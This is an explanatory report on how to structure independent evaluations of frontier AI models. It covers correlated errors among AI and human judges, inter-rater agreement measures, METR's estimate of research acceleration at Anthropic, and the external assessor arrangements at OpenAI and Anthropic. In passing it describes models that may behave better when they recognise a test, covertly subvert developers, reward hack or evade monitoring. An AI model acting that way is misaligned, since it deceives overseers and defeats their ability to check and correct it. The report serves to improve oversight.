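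Scarinci and colleagues also compared ways of filling a three-member panel. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. The error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Kohli's smaller difference between developers is compatible with this, because his same-developer pairs were also two different models. Rewording the instructions evidently adds less than adding another model, even if models from different developers are more alike than their brands suggest.

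### Hard cases or similar judges?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same overlap on a larger scale, across more than 350 models. According to Kohli's summary, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. The overlap makes AI judges too generous. A model used to grade others overstated the accuracy of every model weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Some judges overrated models from their own developer by even more.

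Human evaluators can also introduce these errors by relying on AI for analysis. METR and Redwood Research delegated much of their analysis of the OpenAI incident to AI agents. Two organisations that use the same model to read transcripts may overlook the same things, even if their staff are very different. Kim and colleagues recommend using cases with known answers to measure a judge's error separately for each model it grades.

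Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such results mean that models are alike. Any two competent test-takers get most easy questions right and many hard ones wrong, so their errors overlap even if they have nothing else in common. They reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to a harder set. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

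Their second experiment complicates this. They had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other developers, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much the hundred people disagreed, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the original task. But a question that people find easy may still be hard for language models.

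The panel's error rate is the same under either explanation, so the effective number is still calculated from the raw correlation. But the explanation determines the remedy. Replacing a judge will help if the judges share a weakness that others don't have. If the cases are hard for everyone, a new judge will fail on them too, and the organiser needs a better test or better access.

### Shared outlook among human evaluators

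People who check AI systems can also share errors, for much the same reasons as the models. If the company behind the biological weapon claim gives every evaluator the same incomplete logs, the gap misleads all of them. If they all use the same public biology questions, they all miss whatever those questions leave out. A panel of only machine-learning researchers might not realise that a plausible laboratory protocol would fail in practice, or that a vague one would be enough for someone with a little training.

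Professional circles can also subtly affect which risks evaluators think to look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen and two co-authors, 2026) raises this concern. As Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), it describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups often have the same professional and social networks and similar ideas about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Friendships between them are also a conflict of interest, but a shared outlook would cause errors even among evaluators who know nobody at the company and have nothing to gain.

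The pool of evaluators is also geographically narrow. Adan and colleagues cite surveys that found auditors concentrated in well-resourced places, and a 2025 study that found people from the Global South consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impacts. A panel drawn from a few wealthy English-speaking cities may well fail to test a safeguard in Kiswahili or Bengali.

This argument is based on whom evaluators know and what they believe rather than on a count of their mistakes. Kohli offers one comparison between people and AI judges on the same tasks. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the AI judges. But he drew those labels at random from each item's hundred answers, so the calculation can't detect that two particular people think alike. It therefore probably overstates how independent specialists who trained together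 would be.

One reply to the monoculture concern is that expertise is scarce. According to Fortune (2026), most frontier AI safety expertise is inside the companies that build the models. An organiser who rules out everyone with a similar background may be left with people who can't do the work, and adding evaluators who are usually wrong makes a majority vote less accurate.

Still, a somewhat less skilled member can be worth having. If any single flag is enough, the three evaluators who each catch 70% of faults but share a blind spot covering 10% of them will together miss about 11% of faults. Replacing one of them with an outsider who catches only 60% of faults but doesn't share the blind spot reduces that to about 6%. Under majority rule, however, the other two would outvote the outsider on the faults in their shared blind spot. The replacement is also worthwhile only if the outsider doesn't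 raise many more false alarms than the person they replace.

Evaluators can differ from one another without being less skilled. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where an AI system will be used, alongside specialists in adversarial testing, data analysis and interviewing. For the weapon claim, an experienced laboratory biologist who has never worked in AI may be a better third member than another red-teamer.

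### Measuring the overlap and choosing members

An organiser can measure correlated errors only on cases where the right answer is known. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the cases. They might include models in which someone has deliberately planted a fault, comparable models without it, and older systems whose faults came to light after release. The cases should resemble the question that the panel will have to answer.
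2. Have each candidate judge every case alone. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. Where feasible, they would slip the test cases into routine work, so that evaluators don't know when someone is testing them.
3. Calculate the correlation for each pair. If two evaluators have error rates e₁ and e₂, then r is the share of cases that both got wrong, minus e₁e₂, divided by √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)). Suppose that each is wrong on 40 of 200 cases, and that both are wrong on 20 of them. Independent evaluators would both be wrong on about eight. Here r = (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375, and three evaluators who overlap this much are worth 1.7.
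4. Repeat the calculation separately for missed faults and false alarms. Two evaluators may raise quite different false alarms and still miss the same faults, which for a weapon claim is the more dangerous overlap.
5. Read the cases that everyone got wrong. In Kohli's experiment, half of the shared failures involved a wrong answer of "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. A pattern like this tells an organiser what to look for in the next member.

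Kohli found that the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 cases. People can grade that many transcripts, but they can't carry out that many investigations inside a company. If the true correlation for a pair of evaluators is 0.4, an estimate from 20 cases could easily be off by 0.5 in either direction, and an estimate from 200 cases could still be off by about 0.15. With only a handful of cases, reading the shared mistakes will be more useful than calculating the correlation. Knowing that two evaluators make similar errors when grading transcripts also doesn't help much in predicting whether they would ask a company for the same documents.

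The organiser should also apply the panel's decision rule to the test cases and compare the panel's verdicts with each member's, since panels with the same effective number can perform very differently. Kohli suggests caution when the effective number is less than half the actual number. This happens when r exceeds 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for a panel of three and 0.125 for a panel of nine.

It makes sense to set a minimum standard of accuracy for panel members and then prefer the qualifying candidates whose errors overlap least. Choosing members from different employers or brands is a poor substitute for measuring this overlap, as Kohli's results with judges from seven developers show. An organiser without enough test cases to measure it can at least appoint people who trained in different disciplines and who use different test questions, AI judges and ways of attacking the safeguards.

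The result of Jo and colleagues' second experiment is a reason to give the same cases to a few people outside the usual pool of evaluators, even if they will never join the panel. If the outsiders solve cases that none of the candidates could, the candidates share a blind spot and the panel needs someone without it. If the outsiders fail too, the organiser should spend the money on a better test before paying for another evaluator.

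## Measuring whether a second evaluator would reach the same verdict

Comparing two evaluators' verdicts shows how much the result depends on who did the checking. This matters even when nobody knows the right answer, because a company that fails one check may look for another evaluator. If the verdicts match, an organiser still can't infer that either is right, because evaluators make some of the same errors.

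Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 AI systems safe or unsafe, and they give the same verdict on 80. On each of the other 20, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore 90% if they are right about all of the 80, but only 10% if they are wrong about all of them. So evaluators who often agree can still be wrong about most systems, though they can't both be highly accurate if they often disagree.

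### Cohen's kappa

Agreement on 80% of cases sounds respectable, but two evaluators who pass most systems would often agree even if they gave out their verdicts at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the evaluators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a system. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

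Suppose the 100 verdicts look like this:

| | Evaluator B passes | Evaluator B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Evaluator A fails | 10 | 10 |

Each evaluator passes 80 systems and fails 20. If they did so at random, they would both pass a system with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ is 0.68. Their actual agreement is 0.80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

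This figure is low because B passes half of the 20 systems that A fails (bottom row). A company whose system fails with A would have an even chance of a pass from B, so it would have good reason to shop around for an evaluator.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. In each row of the next table, the evaluators agree on 80 systems and disagree on 20, with each evaluator failing ten systems that the other passes.

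| Both pass | Both fail | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the last row, neither evaluator ever confirms the other's finding of a fault, and the raw agreement doesn't show this. But the table also shows that comparing kappas from different sets of systems can mislead, since two evaluators can get a low kappa just because most of the systems they judged were fine. It is best to publish all four counts along with kappa.

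A hundred cases also give only a rough estimate of kappa. Its standard error is approximately √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n)/(1 − pₑ), or 0.125 here, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.62. Unlike the error correlation in the previous section, kappa doesn't require cases with known answers. An organiser can calculate it from ordinary work, as long as two evaluators judged the same cases separately.

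### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether a second committee would accept the same papers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme, split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%).

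That gives a kappa of 0.33, slightly lower than in the example above, and the pattern is similar. Each committee rejected 82% of the papers the other rejected, but accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

Alina Beygelzimer and three co-chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and rerunning the reviews would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers and that kappa was about 0.35. The chairs concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

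Each committee had several people read and discuss every paper, so the low kappas measure how well one panel's verdict predicts another panel's, rather than how well one reviewer's predicts another's.

Cortes and Lawrence later examined accuracy too. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the citations each paper had received since. They found no correlation among the accepted papers, but they did find one among the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the committees' decisions showed a similar pattern, with much better agreement on which papers to reject than on which to accept.

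Evaluators of an AI system should agree more often than conference reviewers do on factual questions, such as whether a model refused a request. Reviewers have to judge originality, which is partly a matter of taste, and a conference with limited places has to accept some of its many middling papers and reject the rest. But judging a model "safe enough" also requires a threshold, and two panels may set it differently.

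### Many analysts and one data set

Evaluators also have to decide how to analyse what they find. Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues isolated this step in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin.

The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would disagree 44% of the time. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their ratings of each other's methods explained little of the spread.

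The teams disagreed less than the count of yes-or-no verdicts suggests. Most of the nine teams also estimated higher odds for darker-skinned players, but their estimates weren't precise enough to be statistically significant.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found something similar when 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and on average a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about each hypothesis. Some teams produced very similar maps of brain activity partway through their analysis but gave opposite final answers. Comparing only the final answers would have hidden this agreement, so it's worth asking evaluators to keep their intermediate results.

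### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has run into the same difficulties with AI models. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given. The American institute reported that the results could change with small differences in method or with the techniques engineers use to make a model run more efficiently. One common technique stores the model's internal numbers with less precision. Two evaluators can therefore be testing slightly different systems under the same model name.

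Singapore led a second exercise, in early 2025, on whether safeguards hold up in different languages. The institutes used the same two models and five categories of harm throughout, and translated a common set of prompts into ten languages, making more than 6,000 prompts in all. Both an AI judge and human annotators graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, but so did the level of agreement between the AI judge and the humans. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for annotators, and more thorough testing of the AI judge's prompt.

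This design is limited as a measure of consistency because institutes generally handled their own languages. If a model did worse in Kiswahili than in Japanese, the model, the translation or the annotators could have been responsible. Having two teams independently annotate the same language would isolate the annotators' effect and provide the counts needed to calculate kappa.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, and Kenya wrote new tasks for it. An agent takes many steps and uses software tools, so its score also depends on which tools it has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. The participants therefore focused on problems of method rather than on the models' scores. All three exercises help show where results diverge, but they provide much less information about how often two institutes would disagree on a verdict.

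### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR faced analytical choices much like those of the 29 football teams when it investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

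Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a lot of the redacted material as having "multiple plausible interpretations" and acknowledges that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The main evidence outsiders can examine is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

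In the main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of models also mattered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from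 about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data quite well.

All of these estimates are above one, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for its size. But they fall on both sides of two, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's test for "dramatic" acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from, say, more computing power.

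In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

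METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, went further and read the October findings as showing that Anthropic had met the policy's test. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that test.

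Very little of this disagreement is about measurement. If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution, the true ratio in October had about a 40% chance of being above two. Two evaluators could agree on every number and still reasonably reach different verdicts, one writing "not yet crossed" and the other "plausibly crossed."

They might also be comparing the current rate with different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August statement as comparing its research speed with what it would be without AI. METR compared the current rate with the past rate. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor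 of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as before but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to settle. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's change, which came in late 2025, could be the same one-off gain from training models to reason, only later. METR thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Its reasons for attributing most of the later acceleration to AI are largely redacted, so an outsider can't tell whether they answer nostalgebraist's objection.

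Two measures differ even on the size and date of the 2024 change. Epoch AI finds a 90% speedup in April 2024 on its own index, and a 40% speedup in October on METR's measure of task length. Epoch AI treats these results as consistent, and both do show that progress sped up that year.

### Finding where two evaluators diverge

Before comparing two answers, an organiser should check that the evaluators answered the same question. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, whereas METR's factor of two refers to overall progress. Cotra shows that the two figures may be compatible. Progress comes from computing power as well as better research methods, so doubling it requires the methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Discovering those methods takes both labour and computing power for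 experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because new ideas get harder to find.

Even "faster" is ambiguous. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster people finish tasks from how much more value they produce. People may use AI to quickly do work that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing, which increases their speed much more than the value they produce.

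If both evaluators asked the same question, they can exchange parts of their work one at a time. Suppose evaluator A finds that a model gives dangerous biological help in 8% of attempts, and evaluator B finds 22%. B first regrades A's transcripts, then reruns A's test items with B's prompts and tools, and finally uses B's own items.

| Test items | Prompts and tools | Grading | Dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|
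| A's | A's | A's | 8% |
| A's | A's | B's | 12% |
| A's | B's | B's | 19% |
| B's | B's | B's | 22% |

Grading accounts for four points of the 14-point gap, prompts and tools for seven, and test items for three. Making the exchanges in a different order might divide the gap somewhat differently, because a better prompt may help more on some items than on others. But regrading is a sensible place to start because it needs no further access to the model.

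Evaluators' thresholds need to be checked separately from their measurements. If evaluator A tolerates dangerous help in up to 15% of attempts and evaluator B in up to 10%, they would give opposite verdicts on a model that both measured at 12%. Writing down the threshold before testing stops evaluators from choosing one that suits the result, though the threshold could still be wrong.

Recording only whether two evaluators agree can hide differences in how they interpret the evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted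 it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

To catch such differences, an organiser can ask each evaluator which evidence the verdict depends on and what finding would reverse it. Evaluators with different access should also say which conclusions rest on confidential material, as METR tried to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Otherwise a reader might attribute a disagreement to the evaluators' judgment when it comes from their different access.

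### When to average, rerun or publish both verdicts

Averaging makes sense when two evaluators measured the same quantity equally well and their results differ only by chance. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, and two evaluators each test it on 50 separately chosen tasks, their scores will differ by up to about 16 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. With 500 tasks each, they will differ by up to about five points. An organiser who sees a ten-point gap between two 50-task tests therefore has no reason to suspect either evaluator and can pool the results.

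Averaging the 8% and 22% in the biological example to get 15% would be a mistake. Half of the gap arose because B's prompts and tools were better at getting the model to help. An attacker could learn to do the same, so B's 22% is the better guide to the danger.

Rerunning a test is worthwhile when a specific difference in the set-up could explain the gap between two evaluators' results, such as a broken tool, a different version of the model or a shorter time limit. Each evaluator should also repeat part of their own test, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. If one evaluator's own results differ from each other as much as they differ from the other evaluator's, replacing the evaluator won't help. Rerunning the same test usually won't settle a dispute about the threshold or the cause of a trend.

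In that case, the organiser should publish both verdicts, with the measurements behind them and the reason they differ. A single number is too easily quoted without its qualifications. AP (2026) summarised METR's assessment in one line as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which leaves out both the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. For Anthropic's threshold, a more useful summary would give the estimate of 1.9, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and the rate that each side used for comparison. Readers could then see that waiting for proof that the figure exceeds two is a choice about how cautious to be, which further analysis of the same scores cannot settle.

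## Dividing the work among organisations

Two evaluators can check each other only if they answer the same question. When a company gives several organisations access, it usually assigns each a different question. An organiser can choose from five basic arrangements, which differ in how much of the work a second evaluator checks.

| Arrangement | What gets a second check | Who sees the whole | Main cost | Where it tends to fail |
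|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | Nothing, unless the body runs two teams | The central body | A large expert staff, though few outsiders need access | One mistake or political decision affects every company |
| Lead evaluator and second reviewer | The recorded evidence and the reasoning | Both, if the reviewer has full access | A few more people, often for a few weeks | The reviewer may not notice what the lead never tested |
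| Divided scope | Only what falls within two assignments | Often only the company | Several access agreements, each for part of the evidence | Faults fall between assignments |
| Full replication | Everything | Every evaluator | Staff, access and exposure of secrets all multiply | Evaluators share blind spots, and the expense limits how often they can do it |
| Reserve panel for disputes | Disputed findings | The original evaluator | Little until a dispute arises, but members need clearance beforehand | Nobody disputes a fault that nobody found |

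### Reviewing the work without repeating it

A second reviewer reads the lead evaluator's methods, data and reasoning but doesn't rerun the tests. The lead is often the company itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them, so its staff retrained them to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Few outsiders have the equipment or expertise to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had outside assessors spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results instead. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it didn't adopt.

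METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. Its confidence in the conclusion rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

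Review is much cheaper than replication, but it catches fewer faults. Suppose the lead evaluator misses 30 faults out of 100, 10 by misreading the evidence and 20 because the tests never revealed them. A reviewer who spots 70% of the misreadings finds 7 of the 30. A second evaluator who runs separate tests, and independently catches 70% of all faults, finds 21. Reviewers can narrow this gap if they have the right to request a few extra experiments, especially ones that could overturn the lead's conclusion.

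### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI planned from the start to divide the work among several assessors. Its September plan centres on safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, built from claims that evidence can test, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI expected the assessors to take different parts of these arguments according to their expertise.

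The agreements it announced in November follow that plan. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of three of the assignments, and Transluce has published its own:

- Apollo Research has six people working on four claims for four months. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion (models covertly working against their developers' intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
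- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can search for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.
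- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

Sorting the assignments by question shows where they overlap.

| Question | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did training encourage or produce misbehaviour? | Yes | Yes, from model internals | Yes, in one large run | No |
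| Do OpenAI's tests reveal misbehaviour? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Have models misbehaved during internal use? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Would monitoring catch it? | Yes, from the model's reasoning | Partly | Planned | No |
| Would the model help a novice build a weapon? | No | No | No | No |

Training gets the most attention, but the three organisations working on it don't form a panel of three. Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI improve its models, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research and METR could both judge whether the same model misbehaved if the run METR is studying produced some of the checkpoints that Apollo Research receives. Even then, Apollo Research is looking for subversion in particular, and METR for misaligned behaviour more generally.

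The overlap on OpenAI's tests is different. A finding by Apollo Research that strong tests don't bring out subversion would be reassuring only if the tests really are strong, and Transluce may find that some of OpenAI's are not. Transluce's work could weaken Apollo Research's conclusion without providing a second verdict on it. Someone would have to read both reports to notice the problem.

Only Apollo Research is examining internal use, so nobody else will check its verdict on that. None of the four organisations is assessing the claim about biological weapons, because OpenAI chose to start with alignment and with safeguards during training and internal use.

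It is also unclear who outside the company's management will see all the assessors' findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the other three assessors did the same, the committee could compare four full reports, but the public will see versions from which OpenAI may have removed confidential material. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff is one of the main ways an evaluator can learn about a problem just outside the assignment. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the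 approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

By these definitions, the four assessors are mainly an example of divided scope, though two of them may form a panel on training. OpenAI could create a definite panel with little extra work, because the organisations already have access. It could give Apollo Research and METR the same checkpoints and one written question, such as whether training made the model more likely to evade monitoring, and have each record an answer before seeing the other's.

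### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has also brought in several organisations but has described their work in less detail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR has the deepest access that Anthropic has announced. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

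Accenture has the broadest assignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work on evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic doesn't specify SecureBio's task in its update, but SecureBio specialises in biological risk.

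These broad assignments leave more room for two organisations to judge the same thing. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's evidence on sabotage, which is largely a question of alignment, and Accenture is to make its own alignment assessments. SecureBio and Accenture could both test whether safeguards stop a novice from getting help with a biological weapon, which would make Anthropic's arrangement more useful than OpenAI's for checking that claim. But the broad descriptions also make gaps harder to spot. An outsider can see from OpenAI's list that only one organisation is examining internal use, but can't make the same check from Anthropic's announcements.

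Kalkar and colleagues propose a record that would help at both companies. Each finding would come with an "evaluation boundary" stating which version and components the evaluator examined, for what uses, with what controls in place, and what the evaluator left out. An organiser could compare these boundaries before the work starts, find questions that no evaluator has been assigned, and decide which questions deserve two evaluators.

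METR works with both companies, which creates another kind of overlap. METR can apply lessons about method from one company at the other, and its findings may be easier to compare than those of two unrelated evaluators. But a blind spot at METR would affect the checks at both companies.

### The price of a second verdict

Full replication is rare for frontier models. In a partial example from 2024, the American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each ran its own tests, and they published a joint report covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

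The benefit of replication depends on how the organiser uses the extra evaluators. Suppose a safety claim has three parts, like the weapon claim, and at most one of them is faulty. Each evaluator who examines a part independently catches a real fault 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. In the next table, one judgment is one evaluator examining one part.

| Arrangement | Judgments on a sound claim | Catches a real fault | Wrongly flags a sound claim |
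|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator per part | 3 | 70% | 27% |
| One per part, with two more for any part flagged | 3.6 on average | 64% | 6% |
| Two per part, with a third if they disagree | 6.5 on average | 78% | 8% |
| Three per part, majority decides | 9 | 78% | 8% |
| Three per part, any flag counts | 9 | 97% | 61% |

Dividing the scope combines the weaknesses of two other arrangements. It misses as many faults as a lone evaluator, because only one organisation checks the faulty part. A sound claim also has to pass three separate checks, so it has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9³).

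If two evaluators examine every part and a third examines only the parts they disagree on, the verdicts are the same as those from a majority vote of three. The third vote can't change the result when the first two agree, and leaving it out in those cases saves about a quarter of the work.

If each part goes to a specialist who catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms 3% of the time, dividing the scope catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 9% of sound claims. This catches more faults than a majority vote of three generalists and requires a third as many judgments. Dividing the scope is reasonable when the questions require quite different skills, as biology and computer security do. It is a poor choice when several organisations could answer the same question about equally well and an error would have very serious consequences.

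The most obvious drawback of replicating an evaluation is the extra staff it requires. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months, and replicating it in full would take a second team of similar size from a field with few qualified people. OpenAI's researchers would also have to explain the same systems twice.

The risk of leaks is harder to estimate. If each organisation had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among four organisations would be nearly 8%. Each leak could expose everything under full replication, but only one part under divided scope. Even experienced evaluators are at risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, although the key was for public models. Each outside tester also adds another place where a model can get out of control, as in the misconfigured cyber test that OpenAI described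 the same month.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an evaluation team, on the company's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A second evaluator could then reuse the same questions without worrying that the company had trained its model on them.

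### A reserve panel for disputes

An organiser who can't afford to replicate everything could call in more evaluators only for contested findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of skilled independent verification organisations (IVOs) for this purpose. OpenAI's current arrangements include nothing similar. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. That process might settle a dispute about the terms of the work, but it doesn't bring in a second team of evaluators to test whether a finding is right.

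In the second row of the table above, two more evaluators check every flag, and the flag is kept if at least one of them agrees. This cuts false alarms from 27% to 6% for very little extra work. It also reduces the share of real faults caught from 70% to 64%, because the added evaluators sometimes both reject a correct finding. Since they check only flags, they never see the 30% of faults that the original evaluator missed.

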